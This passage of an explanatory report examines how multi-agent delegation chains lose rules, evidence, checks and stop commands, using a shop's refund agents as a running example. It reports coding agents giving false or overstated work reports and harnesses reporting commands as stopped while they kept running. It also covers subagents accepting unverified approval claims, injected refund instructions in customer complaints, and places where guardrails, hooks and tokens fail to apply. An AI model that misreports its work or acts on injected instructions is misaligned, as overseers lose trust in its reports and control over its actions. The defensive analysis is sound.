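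Telling executors to report blocked pages had mixed results. On recent growth figures, GPT-5's accuracy under forced delegation rose from 35% to 44%, still below the single agent's 89%. The accuracy of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b fell from 73% to 64%.

Reports can also be wrong about what the agent did. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports against the agents' own records and found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or that the records didn't support. In a separate set of cases, where users had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted the problem, the most common fault was overstated success. One agent said its fix ensured that a database's tables would exist, but its routine discarded every command that would have created them. The user found out by restarting the server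 and getting the same errors.

These single agents reported to people, who could restart a server and check for themselves. In the shop, the orchestrator would receive "60 refunds issued, all within policy" and include it in its own summary for the assistant. By the time the report reached the manager, she couldn't tell whether the subagent had compared each amount with the cap or only assumed that the list complied, unless she opened the payment records herself.

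### Requests that nobody questions

An agent further down the chain could catch a missing or garbled rule, but the zone of indifference makes this less likely. Tomašev and colleagues warn that as chains lengthen, each agent can become an "unthinking router" for any request that looks acceptable.

Information can be lost because of an authority gradient, a term from aviation for a gap in rank or experience that hinders communication. Senior people may leave things out because they assume juniors know them, and juniors may not voice their doubts. A subagent trained to follow instructions and please whoever gives them may be similarly reluctant to object.

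Stojanovska and colleagues recorded a case in which GPT-5, as orchestrator, told its executor that *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel, was a film. The executor came across the novel three times in its search results but still answered the question about a film, guessing 1913, and GPT-5 adopted that answer. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) similarly reports that in teams whose members hold private information, agents that notice a contradiction often don't act on it. They sometimes redo another agent's calculation, but they never check its statements about the state of outside systems. A refund subagent that behaved this way would accept a 140-dollar refund marked "approved by manager" without looking for the approval.

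### Facts that only one agent holds

Splitting work among agents also splits the evidence among them. Suppose a customer complains separately about two damaged 60-dollar items from the same order. The lookup subagent can see that the complaints concern the same order, but the refund subagent receives two 60-dollar requests, both under the cap. The manager might well have wanted a say in a 120-dollar refund, but no agent has a reason to ask her unless the lookup subagent mentions the connection and another agent treats it as important.

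Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) defines it as a decision that no member can get right from their own facts, but that the group can get right by pooling what its members know. Researchers have studied it in people since 1985. According to a meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026), human groups facing a hidden profile talk much more about facts they all know than about facts only some of them know. They also find the right answer less often than groups whose members all have the full facts.

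Anthropic gave groups of four agents hidden profiles, tasks in which a group can identify the best option only by pooling facts its members hold separately. The tasks concerned hiring, investment or buying property. Each model went through 400 decisions, which the groups made by majority vote. Most groups chose the wrong option after discussion. Anthropic notes that in human groups, people either never mention the decisive fact or don't press it once a consensus has formed, and its own results fit that pattern.

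Telling agents to trust each other more would not solve this. In another Anthropic test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent's choices got worse as that scout lied more often, and a more trusting agent would have done even worse.

The four agents were peers with no orchestrator, so the experiment is only limited evidence about a chain of command. But since a single agent with all the facts did well, an orchestrator might too if its subagents reported facts and not just conclusions. It could see the problem in a list of the refunds with their order numbers, but not in the statement "Both refunds are within the limit."

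### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to store constraints as data, outside the text that agents rewrite and summarize. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any constraints into a separate list and attach the list to every summary. More than 90% of the constraints then survived. On two-choice questions about whether to comply, the model's accuracy rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to 93–96%. Extraction took at most 13 seconds for a history of 100,000 tokens (word fragments).

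A simpler program that searches for rule-like sentences also helps. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026), restoring those sentences to a history cut to a tenth of its length raised the share of surviving constraints from 2% to 60%.

Neither team tested a chain of agents. In a chain, the refund subagent's "user" is the orchestrator, so a list built from the orchestrator's messages would miss whatever the orchestrator had left out. The harness would have to copy the manager's own words to every layer. The e-mail subagent would then receive a refund cap it doesn't need, and a longer list of such rules would become clutter. An agent may also ignore a rule it can read, so it is safer for the harness to enforce a fixed limit like 100 dollars as a permission.

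Passing full traces upward would restore the evidence that short reports leave out. Stojanovska and colleagues point out that this would lose much of the benefit of delegating, because the orchestrator would have to read everything its subagents had read. Even a complete transcript may not reveal why an agent decided as it did. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) describes chains of three models judging whether voters should recall an official. Some of the models were shown a coordinated set of social media comments. The models almost never repeated the comments' claims, so an auditor reading their output would have found little trace of them.

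The harness could instead store the trace for anyone who doubts a report, but agents may not make good use of it. Salle and colleagues saved an agent's full history to a file before compaction and found that task scores didn't improve, though they didn't measure whether this helped agents keep to their rules.

Structured reports are easier to read. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, instructs the orchestrator to give each subagent explicit constraints and acceptance criteria, to reuse a result only if it satisfies a named "return contract", and to preserve identifiers, sources and the results of checks. But a structured report can still be false. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), worker agents return a status such as DONE or BLOCKED, and a separate mechanism validates the work because the status may not match what they achieved.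 Weak models can also lose information when they write in a fixed format. Zeng's small model lost about 20% of the facts when it converted a brief into a fixed form, although it then lost fewer as the brief was passed along than it did with free prose.

Comparing reports with records seems the most reliable of these measures. Yang and colleagues built a detector that reads a report along with the agent's full record. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points more than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. However, the detector needs a strong model to read the whole record. The shop could get much of the benefit more cheaply by having a program compare each reported refund with Stripe's list.

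### What separate contexts keep out

Giving the refund subagent its own context can keep it from seeing the cap, but also keeps out much irrelevant text. *SemaClaw* argues that a subagent with its own context can do detailed work without filling up the orchestrator's, which helps the orchestrator keep track of the larger task.

Several of the single-agent experiments support this. Laban and colleagues found that irrelevant files worsened the damage to documents. When Gamage added twenty unneeded tool descriptions, Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point ban at turn 5 dropped from 60% to 10%. In one of Wang and colleagues' settings, summaries kept about 90% of constraints from short histories and far fewer from long ones. A new subagent whose short task includes the cap may therefore follow it better than a single agent that read it 150 complaints ago. In *Lost in Delegation*, one of the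 models, a small Qwen model, did better with forced delegation in six of eight conditions.

Separating agents can also keep harmful text from reaching an agent that could act on it. A customer's complaint could include instructions meant to hijack the agent, such as a command to refund 900 dollars. If the lookup subagent reads the complaints and passes on only order numbers and damage codes, the instructions never reach the agent that can issue refunds. The lookup subagent could still be fooled into passing on a false code, but it could do much less harm.

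This is a reason for the shop to treat the two kinds of text differently. The harness can copy the manager's rules word for word to every agent that needs them, and pass on only a few checkable fields from the complaints.

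## Which checks and permissions reach the lower layers

Copying the manager's 100-dollar rule to every agent still relies on each agent to obey it. Software can enforce the rule instead, either with a check before each refund or with a permission that doesn't cover refunds over 100 dollars. Either works only if it applies at the layer that issues the refund, and some common checks apply only at the top of the chain.

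### Checks at the two ends

OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, the Agents SDK, includes automatic checks called guardrails. An input guardrail examines a request before the agent works on it, an output guardrail examines the final answer, and a tool guardrail examines the input or output of a tool call. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the toolkit applies input guardrails only to the first agent in the chain and output guardrails only to whichever agent gives the final answer. A tool guardrail covers just those function tools to which the developer has attached it.

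Suppose the shop builds its refund branch with this toolkit. The developer gives every agent an input and an output guardrail, and adds a tool guardrail and an approval gate to the function that issues refunds.

| Step in the refund branch | Check that runs |
|---|---|
| The manager's request reaches the assistant | Input guardrail |
| The assistant instructs the orchestrator | None |
| The orchestrator instructs the refund subagent | None |
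| The refund subagent calls the refund function | Tool guardrail and approval gate |
| The refund subagent reports to the orchestrator | None |
| The orchestrator reports to the assistant | None |
| The assistant answers the manager | Output guardrail |

The four uncovered steps are where agents rewrite instructions and summarize results, so the cap is most likely to disappear there. The orchestrator and the subagent have guardrails in the code, but these never run. The input guardrail would allow the manager's request, which still contains the cap, and the output guardrail would allow "60 refunds issued, all within policy."

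Reorganizing the agents can change which checks run, even if no one deletes a check. If a triage agent hands a customer over to a refund agent, the refund agent gives the final answer, so its output guardrail runs instead of the triage agent's.

OpenAI advises developers who need a check on every tool call to put it next to the tool that has the side effect. In the shop, the refund function itself could reject any amount above 100 dollars that lacks a recorded approval. This would work regardless of how many agents were above it or what they had forgotten. The check can read the amount from the call, but it would need the order record to tell a late parcel from a damaged one. It would also allow the two 60-dollar refunds for the same order unless the function added up the refunds for each order.

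Developers can run an input guardrail in parallel with the agent to save time, but the agent may then start work before the guardrail detects a problem. The delay is harmless if the agent has only looked up an order, but the guardrail may be too late if the agent has sent an e-mail.

Approval gates reach further down than input and output guardrails. If a developer marks a tool as needing approval, the request comes back to the application even when the tool belongs to a nested agent or to one that took over in a handoff. The harness saves the state of the run, and the application approves or rejects the call and then resumes. (Whether everything else waits in the meantime is a separate matter.)

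The application still has to show the request to a person. OpenAI's sample code prints the tool's name and then approves the call automatically, as a placeholder for a real decision, so an application that used the code unchanged would approve every call. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the exact proposed action and refusing it if the review times out. Both practices would make sense for refunds.

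### Rules that cover a whole session

Some checks in Claude Code apply at every depth. A hook is a script that the harness runs at a set moment, such as before each tool call. According to Anthropic's documentation, hooks in the settings file run before tool calls by subagents as well as the main agent. One hook that checks the amount of each refund could therefore enforce the cap for every agent in the session. Deny rules in the settings, such as a ban on uploading code to a shared repository, also apply to both the main agent and its subagents.

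Hooks can also fail without anyone noticing. On macOS and Linux, a script that lacks permission to run blocks nothing. Users can define hooks for a single subagent in its own file, but if that file belongs to a project folder the user hasn't marked as trusted, Claude Code runs the subagent without the hooks and records this only in a debug log. It's safer to test a hook by asking the subagent to do something forbidden, as Anthropic suggests in its example of a subagent that may only read a database.

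Permission modes, which determine how much Claude Code does without asking, also pass down to subagents in ways a user might not expect. If the main conversation accepts file edits automatically or skips permission prompts, its subagents do the same, even if the user gave one of them a stricter mode. A subagent's own mode generally applies only when the main conversation is in a more cautious mode. Even then, the subagent can't skip permission prompts altogether, but the user can let it edit files without asking while the main conversation still asks. A subagent can therefore have a permission its parent lacks, which strict attenuation would rule out.

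In Claude Code, subagents run in the background by default. When one needs permission, a prompt with the subagent's name appears in the main session, and the user can reject that one call without stopping the subagent. But if the user gives a lasting answer, such as permission for the rest of the session, Claude Code applies it to the whole session. A manager who is tired of prompts from an e-mail subagent could loosen the rules for every other agent without meaning to.

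Subagents also lack the tool that the main agent uses to ask the user questions. A refund subagent that is unsure about a late parcel can mention this in its report, or trigger a permission prompt by attempting the refund, but it can't ask the manager what she meant.

Claude Code lets subagents start subagents of their own, up to three layers below the main conversation by default. At the limit, the harness stops offering the tool for starting agents or, for a subagent that copies its parent's whole conversation, makes the tool return an error. Users can change the limit or turn nesting off. A user who runs a custom agent as the main agent can also list which types of subagent it may start, but Claude Code ignores such a list in a subagent's definition.

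At every layer, a message from another agent can't count as the user's approval of a permission prompt or change a subagent's permission settings. An orchestrator therefore can't get past a permission prompt by writing "approved by manager". If no prompt applies to the action, though, the subagent may still believe the claim and act on it. Claude Code also labels each subagent's report with a note that any approval mentioned in the report does not carry the user's authority.

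The effect of the manager's rule therefore depends on where she puts it. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, an ordinary subagent receives a rule typed into the main conversation only if its parent repeats it. Most subagents load the project's instruction file, so a rule written there usually reaches them, but only as text that they may not follow. A hook enforces the rule whether or not the subagent has read it.

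### What subagents get by default

Claude Code subagents get nearly all of the main conversation's tools unless their definitions limit the set, but subagents that run in the background get fewer built-in tools. Open-source systems can restrict subagents less. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) examined three, including OpenClaw, a popular personal agent that gave subagents every tool except four for managing sessions. OpenClaw's subagents could run shell commands, change files and browse the web, and they could use the parent's saved logins if they had none of their own.

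The other two systems, Hermes and Agent Zero, passed less of the parent's memory to subagents, but neither checked whether a tool suited a subagent's role when the subagent called it. Hermes identified critical commands by keywords and asked the user to confirm them.

Broad defaults are convenient because a new subagent works without any setup, but splitting work among subagents doesn't by itself limit each one's permissions to its task. With OpenClaw's defaults, the shop's e-mail subagent would have access to the payment service until someone revoked it.

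### The confused deputy

Limiting an agent's tools controls which functions it can call, but not whose instructions it follows when it calls them. The refund subagent has the shop's permission to refund any order, and it takes the details of each refund from text that customers wrote. If a complaint contains another customer's order number, the subagent may refund that order by sending Stripe a valid request from the shop.

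This is known as the confused deputy problem, after an incident that Hardy recounted in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, had a compiler with permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission rather than the user's and let the compiler overwrite the file, so the billing information was lost.

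According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Adding rules didn't solve the problem, because each new exception either opened a security hole or broke a legitimate program. At one point the conditions for opening a file contained fourteen ANDs and ORs. Tymshare then let programs "switch hats" between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

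Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, which both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name, and a user without access to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

In a delegation chain, every agent that acts on someone else's text can become a confused deputy. The refund subagent combines the manager's authority, the orchestrator's instructions and the customers' claims. To apply Hardy's solution, the shop's order system could check that each eligible order belongs to the customer who complained, then issue a permission for one refund on that order, up to the price paid. The subagent could issue refunds only with these permissions. Putting another customer's order number in a complaint would have no effect, because the number alone would not authorize a refund.

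For high-stakes work, Tomašev and colleagues recommend giving agents access only when a task needs it and only until the task ends, with a person's approval if necessary. For routine, reversible tasks, they would allow standing permissions to avoid delays.

### Passing a permission down the chain

Programs usually prove their permission with an access token, a string of characters that a service accepts as evidence of what the holder may do. These tokens are unrelated to the word fragments, also called tokens, that language models process. An agent can pass its access token down the chain unchanged, exchange it for one with fewer permissions, or reduce its permissions without involving another party.

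The simplest way to pass permissions to lower layers is to reuse the whole credential. In *MCP's Identity Crisis* (2025), the blogger peteski22 looked at the official programs that connect agents to Grafana, GitHub and Stripe through MCP, the open standard for linking models to tools. In the setups shown, each program loaded one fixed credential when it started. Stripe then can't tell from the credential whether a request comes from the manager or from a subagent three layers below her. If she withdraws the credential, every agent that relies on it loses access. Stripe now lets users revoke agent sessions separately, which is an improvement, but it still couldn't tell apart two subagents sharing a session.

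peteski22 argues that the developers were responding sensibly to the constraints. MCP's security guidance forbids a connecting program from passing on the token it received, and no standard existed for telling the service behind it which user was asking.

The second method uses OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to an account. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) specifies how a program can trade one token for another. In the shop, the orchestrator might hold a token that covers orders, refunds and e-mail. It would send this token to an authorization server, the system that issues tokens, and request one that covers only refunds at the payment service. The server would check the request against its policy and issue the new token, which the orchestrator would pass to the refund subagent. In the specification's example, the new token lasts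 one minute.

The new token can use either impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, the payment service can't distinguish the subagent from the manager. With delegation, the token names the manager as the person represented and the subagent as the current actor. It can also list the earlier actors, here the orchestrator and the assistant, nested one inside another.

This list makes requests easier to trace but does less to help services refuse them. Jones and colleagues specify that earlier actors are "informational only", and that services must not consider them when deciding whether to allow a request. An investigator could trace a wrong refund through the chain, but a payment service that followed the standard couldn't reject a refund on the grounds that an untrusted agent had handled the request earlier in the chain.

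### Tokens that the holder can narrow

Exchanging tokens requires contacting the authorization server at each step. Macaroons, tokens that Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in *Macaroons* (2014), let the holder add restrictions without contacting anyone. They rely on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the key.

Suppose the payment service has a secret key K and issues a macaroon with the identifier *id*. The codes are then

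s₀ = HMAC(K, *id*)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "refunds only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "amount at most 100 dollars")

A macaroon contains the identifier, the restrictions and only the latest code. The orchestrator has s₁, so it can add the 100-dollar limit by computing s₂. The refund subagent receives s₂ and can add further restrictions, but it can't remove the limit, because that would require s₁. The payment service has K, so it can recompute the whole series and detect any change. It then checks whether the request satisfies every restriction.

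A restriction can also require proof from another system. For refunds above 100 dollars, the shop could create a second macaroon that works only with fresh proof from a program that records the manager's approvals. The payment service would then enforce her approval gate, and no agent in between could skip it.

Tomašev and colleagues propose delegation capability tokens based on this idea. In one example, a token lets an agent read one folder in an online drive and nothing else. Each agent in the chain could add limits to suit the subtask it delegates. They also suggest rules about which permissions an agent may pass on, since an agent competent to use a permission may not be competent to judge who else should have it.

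Macaroons allow the holder to narrow a permission but don't require it. An orchestrator that omits the cap from its instructions could also omit it from the token, passing on its own macaroon unchanged. It would be safer for the harness to add the restriction, using the manager's settings.

The restrictions also apply to each request separately. Sixty refunds of up to 100 dollars each could total 6,000 dollars without breaking the limit. To cap the total, some system has to keep track of it. AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, addresses part of this problem with signed mandates, which Tomašev and colleagues say cap what a delegator can lose.

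The larger obstacle is adoption. The shop would need Stripe to support macaroons, because only the service that issued an ordinary macaroon can verify it. Madden (2024), in the talk *Macaroons*, listed the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use them and called the most common software library quirky and not widely liked.

Today the shop can keep the Stripe key inside a small, separate program. The subagent would send its refund requests to this program, which would apply the limits, keep the running total and forward permitted requests to Stripe. Birgisson and colleagues point out that such intermediaries add delay, reduce transparency and must be trusted. These drawbacks seem small for a few dozen refunds, and the program is also a natural place for the check that OpenAI recommends putting next to the tool.

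### Gaps in the agent protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers the connection between an agent and a tool better than it covers the rest of the chain. Authorization was optional in the November 2025 version, and the authorization rules were for web connections, not for tools that run as local programs, according to the protocol's *Authorization* (2025). Authorization was still optional in the July 2026 revision, according to the software company WorkOS (2026). When developers use it, the authorization server issues short-lived tokens for one particular MCP server (the program that offers the tools), which must check that each token is meant for it.

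This prevents an agent from using the same token everywhere, but it doesn't settle how the MCP server, when it calls another service, should prove whose request it is handling. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a typical setup can involve several systems and organizations. Token exchange could cover the extra step, but only if the next service accepted the resulting tokens.

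Tomašev and colleagues, writing in February 2026, found that MCP had no layer of rules for long delegation chains and gave callers either full use of a tool or none. The second point is slightly overstated, since some developers split a tool into reading and writing versions, but the protocol leaves this to them.

A2A is a protocol that lets agents find each other and exchange tasks. A subagent can use it to report problems while it works, which helps the delegator redirect or reassign the task. But according to Tomašev and colleagues, A2A has no standard place for a chain of signatures showing who delegated what, and it accepts a task as complete when the subagent marks it complete.

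Proposals to record the chain properly are at an early stage. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, received several drafts in 2026. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) argues that token exchange lacks common rules for preserving and validating the list of actors from one exchange to the next. It defines six formats, some of which disclose only part of the chain. Partial disclosure could help when agent B doesn't want agent A to know B's supplier, but A would then have less to inspect.

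*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent actors across several kinds of token. A third draft, the IETF's *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026), adds a separate delegation record next to the existing list of actors. These drafts compete or overlap, and none has been adopted as a standard, so a company that builds on one may have to change its system later.

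### How long a withdrawn token keeps working

Suppose the refund subagent receives a one-hour token at noon and starts on a list of 60 refunds, issuing one every ten seconds. At 12:05, after 30 refunds, the manager notices the late parcels and withdraws the token. How many more refunds go through depends on how the payment service checks tokens.

Many tokens carry a signature and an expiry time that a service can check without contacting the issuer. Despite the withdrawal, such a service would accept the token for another 55 minutes. The subagent needs only five minutes to finish the list, and the remaining refunds, at up to 100 dollars each, could cost the shop 3,000 dollars. If the service checks with the issuer on every request, the token stops working within seconds.

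| Type of check | Refunds after the withdrawal | Contacts with the issuer per hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, one-hour token | 30 | 1 |
| Offline, one-minute tokens | Up to 6 | 60 |
| Ask the issuer every time | 0 or 1 | 360 |

One-minute tokens are a compromise. The subagent has to keep requesting new ones, and once its permission is withdrawn, the issuer refuses the next request. Birgisson and colleagues list short-lived tokens as one of four general strategies for revocation. The others are to require recent proof that the permission is still valid, to consult an external record such as a list of revoked tokens, and to split the permission into parts that the holder has to collect again. Because macaroons take little computation to create, they can expire after seconds.

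Asking the issuer every time adds some delay. If each check took 50 milliseconds, 60 refunds would take three seconds longer in total, which nobody in the shop would notice. The effect would be noticeable in a service that handles 1,000 requests a second, because the issuer would have to process 1,000 checks a second.

The reduced availability may matter more. Suppose the payment service and the issuer each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. Each is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, so if every refund needs both, refunds are unavailable for about 86 minutes. The payment service could accept tokens without checking while the issuer is down, but then the manager couldn't revoke anything during an outage. With one-hour tokens and offline checks, a ten-minute outage would affect only the agents that needed a new token during it.

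Fresh checks are easier to justify for actions that can't be undone. The shop could let order lookups rely on offline checks and require a fresh check for every refund. An hour of unwanted lookups would do little harm as long as the data stayed within the shop.

### Revoking a whole chain

Extra layers can make the delay much longer. Jones and colleagues note that exchanging a token creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. Some systems pass a revocation on to the tokens obtained by exchange, but the standard doesn't require it. So if the manager withdraws the orchestrator's token, the refund subagent's may keep working. Checking the subagent's token with the issuer every time wouldn't help if the issuer had no record linking the two.

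In the worst case, the delay grows with every exchange. Suppose each new token lasts an hour. The orchestrator exchanges its token at 12:04, a minute before the manager withdraws it, and passes the new one to the refund subagent. This token works until 13:04. At 13:03, the subagent exchanges it for another, which works until 14:03. The two exchanges extend the delay from 55 minutes to almost two hours, and a third could add nearly another hour.

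The issuer can prevent this growth by never letting a new token outlast the one it came from. The delay is then at most 55 minutes, however long the chain. Macaroons have this limit built in, because a holder can add an earlier expiry time but can't remove the original one. The payment service could also cancel a macaroon and everything derived from it at once by discarding the key K. To cut off only the refund subagent, the service would need a restriction that identifies that subagent's copy.

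Tomašev and colleagues want revocation to work automatically across the chain. If a monitoring system detected suspicious behavior, or an agent's reputation score suddenly dropped, the system would immediately invalidate all active tokens involved. This would be faster than waiting for the manager to notice, but a false alarm would interrupt legitimate work in every branch below.

Revocation covers only the credentials that someone remembers to revoke. On a system like OpenClaw, a subagent that loses its own login may still be able to use its parent's. The subagent also keeps running after its refunds fail, and it can retry them or use any other tools it has.

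## Whether a stop command reaches every layer

The manager needs a stop command to halt the subagent itself, such as a reject button, a cancel button or a time limit. These act on the harness, which must then hold back or interrupt work that may be running several layers below. The manager sees only the harness's acknowledgment. If her screen reads "cancelled" while a refund is still on its way to Stripe, the cancel button has not given her a real way to intervene.

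### What people expect a stop to do

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested these controls in agent frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to build a harness. Khan began by writing down what people assume the controls do, as a contract with four clauses:

- Approval: while a run is paused for a decision, none of its gated actions takes effect.
- Rejection: a rejected action never takes effect.
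- Resumption: when the run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
- Cancellation and timeouts: once the caller sees that the run has stopped, nothing further from it takes effect.

An action takes effect at its commit point, so a subagent may keep calculating after a stop as long as it changes nothing outside itself. The contract also doesn't guarantee that anyone will ever decide whether a paused refund should go through.

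No framework developer has formally promised all this. Khan infers the contract from the names of the controls, practical guides and documentation. The documentation for LangGraph, a widely used framework, describes its approval feature as a way to "pause graph execution", which seems to mean the whole workflow rather than one branch. Khan calls the result a mismatch between expectation and behavior, and leaves the developers to say which cases are bugs.

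### Four failures in the refund branch

Suppose a customer complains about a damaged $140 lamp, and the orchestrator starts the refund and e-mail subagents at the same time. The refund needs the manager's approval, but the e-mail tells the customer that the money is on its way.

When the refund subagent asks for approval, its branch pauses. The e-mail subagent is on a different branch of the same step, so it still sends its message. By the time the manager rejects the request, the customer already has a written promise of a refund. Khan calls this a sibling leak. It would be worse if the second branch made a payment.

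Resuming a paused step can repeat work it has already done. Suppose a step sends the customer a 20-dollar partial refund for a broken lampshade, then asks the manager whether to refund the rest. When she approves an hour later, some frameworks resume by running the step again from the beginning, so the customer gets another 20 dollars. Stripe would reject a second full refund because it would exceed the original charge, but two partial refunds can stay within that limit, so this check wouldn't catch the duplicate.

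Cancelling a task can leave part of it running. A harness often runs a slow tool on a separate thread, a line of execution that proceeds alongside the main program. If the manager cancels while the refund function is running there, the harness may stop waiting for the function and report the cancellation, even though the thread continues and the refund goes through.

A time limit can fail in the same way without anyone pressing a stop button. If the orchestrator allows ten seconds for a partial refund and Stripe takes longer, the orchestrator receives a timeout and may sensibly try again, and then both requests succeed.

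### Results from six frameworks

Khan wrote a minimal program for each failure and defined in advance what would count as a failure. The programs used plain functions instead of agents running on a language model, and each function wrote to a log when a real agent would have sent an e-mail or issued a refund. The results therefore describe the frameworks and don't depend on how a model behaves.

| Framework | Action on a parallel branch runs during the pause | Action repeats on resuming | Action on a separate thread continues after cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
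|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No gate before actions | Not tested | Yes | Yes, but it reports the timeout only afterwards |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes, even without a separate thread | Yes |

All five frameworks that offer an approval gate before an action had the sibling leak. (CrewAI collects a person's feedback only after the tool has run.) In every case the leaked action finished before the framework returned control to the program that could pass on the manager's decision, so a faster decision couldn't have prevented it.

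The other failures were less uniform, which suggests that developers can avoid them. Three frameworks avoid repeating actions by keeping a record of completed work when they pause. LangGraph does repeat them, as described in its documentation. OpenAI's toolkit rejects time limits on tools it can't interrupt, so developers learn of the problem while building the system.

Whether cancelling works depends on details that the manager can't see. In three of the Python frameworks, Khan also tried tools written so that the program could interrupt them while they waited. These stopped cleanly, except when they ran on a separate thread. In LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even tools written to be interruptible kept running after the framework had acknowledged the cancellation.

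A complete harness also falsely reported that commands had stopped. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes tests on Joshi's own desktop program. When Joshi interrupted a 30-second command, the harness immediately reported it as aborted, but the command ran to the end in all three trials. A command with a three-second limit also finished its work after the harness had reported a timeout.

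Other parts of Joshi's stop button passed their tests. After a stop, no new tools started, helper agents stopped, and the harness withdrew any open approval requests. Otherwise, a manager who later clicked "approve" on a leftover request could start a step she had already stopped.

Khan ran the same four tests on Temporal, a prominent workflow engine that a developer might use to replace the framework after reading these results. Workflow engines are built to carry long jobs through crashes. Temporal records each completed step and returns the recorded result when it resumes, so nothing ran twice. The other three problems remained. An action on a parallel branch ran while the workflow waited for approval, an action that had exceeded its time limit still took effect, and cancelling worked only for actions that sent regular "heartbeat" signals. Temporal delivers the cancellation in its reply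 to those signals. It documents how its cancellations and timeouts behave and never implies that a wait in one branch pauses the others, so Khan doesn't count the action on the parallel branch as a broken promise.

### How often the leak would happen

A sibling leak requires two actions to run side by side. Khan measured how often language models create this situation by requesting a sensitive action and a harmless lookup in the same turn. On ten tasks Khan wrote, GPT-4o did so in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. A DeepSeek model, tested through DeepSeek's own service, never did.

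Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks most likely to cause trouble 100 times each per model. The sensitive action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with a Llama model, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek. The leak occurred every time a model made the two requests together, an almost guaranteed result because Khan's workflow put the approval and the sensitive action on side-by-side branches. The 215 figure therefore mainly reflects how readily these models combine requests on tasks chosen to make them do so.

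Ordinary work looked much safer when Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations for shops and airlines. The models mostly gathered information in parallel and then acted one step at a time. Of the 71 batches of tool calls that included a sensitive action, none also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested two sensitive actions together in 9 of its 52 batches, and Claude never did. Khan calls the gap latent because it rarely appears while models work this way.

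The shop shouldn't rely on the habit. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs consisting of two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Refunding a customer and emailing her is the same kind of job. In τ-bench's own solutions, 45 of the 115 retail tasks need at least two actions that change something. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may combine requests more or less often. An orchestrator that starts several subagents side by side also creates the parallel branches, even if its model tends to request one action at a time.

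Khan found 13 public bug reports of these failures across three projects, including work that ran twice when resumed and work that continued after a cancellation. Five concern frameworks mishandling several approval requests at once, but none describes an action that took effect while a person was still deciding. Khan suggests that people may not notice when this happens, or may blame the tool. That is plausible, but the sibling leak still has no documented case outside the experiments.

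### Breadth, depth and delay

To see which arrangements let actions take effect while a workflow is paused for approval, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph. Each had three to eight steps, one approval gate and one to three actions. LangGraph works in rounds, running every step that is ready before starting the next round. All 577 actions in the same round as the gate took effect during the pause. None of the 331 actions on parallel branches in later rounds did, nor did any of the 363 actions downstream of the gate.

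The approval failure comes from breadth, because a pause keeps the next round from starting but doesn't interrupt the current one. Depth below the gate did no harm in this test, since everything downstream waited for the decision, however many steps away it was. The easiest fix for the shop is therefore to start the e-mail subagent only after the manager has decided on the refund. The e-mails would go out later, but few customers would mind.

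Repeated actions need neither breadth nor depth, because a single agent with a single step can have that problem.

Cancellations and timeouts probably get less reliable with depth, because at every boundary between layers, the upper layer can stop waiting while the lower one continues. Khan tested only one boundary, between a framework and its tool, so the effect of a long chain is still unmeasured. The bug reports do include a nested LangGraph workflow that didn't stop when cancelled, and complaints that cancellations never reached the deepest active agent.

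Adding layers can also slow down a working stop command. Suppose the assistant and the orchestrator check for a stop only between steps, which take up to 30 seconds, while the refund subagent checks after each refund, every ten seconds. If each agent passes the command to the next, it could take 70 seconds to reach the subagent, enough time for seven refunds. If the harness sends the command to all three agents at once, at most one more refund goes through.

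### One gate outside the framework

Khan argues that a framework with parallel branches has three options. It can make every sensitive action wait until all approvals in that step are settled, which gives up some of the speed of working in parallel. It can let actions run before those approvals are settled. Or it can check each action against a record of decisions just before the commit point, using a component that the parallel schedule doesn't control.

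Khan built such a component, called SoundGate, as a separate program. Before a tool does anything that affects the outside world, it submits the action to the gate. The submission contains an identifier for the run, a name for the action such as "refund for order 1182", and a flag for whether it needs approval. The gate then goes through a fixed series of checks:

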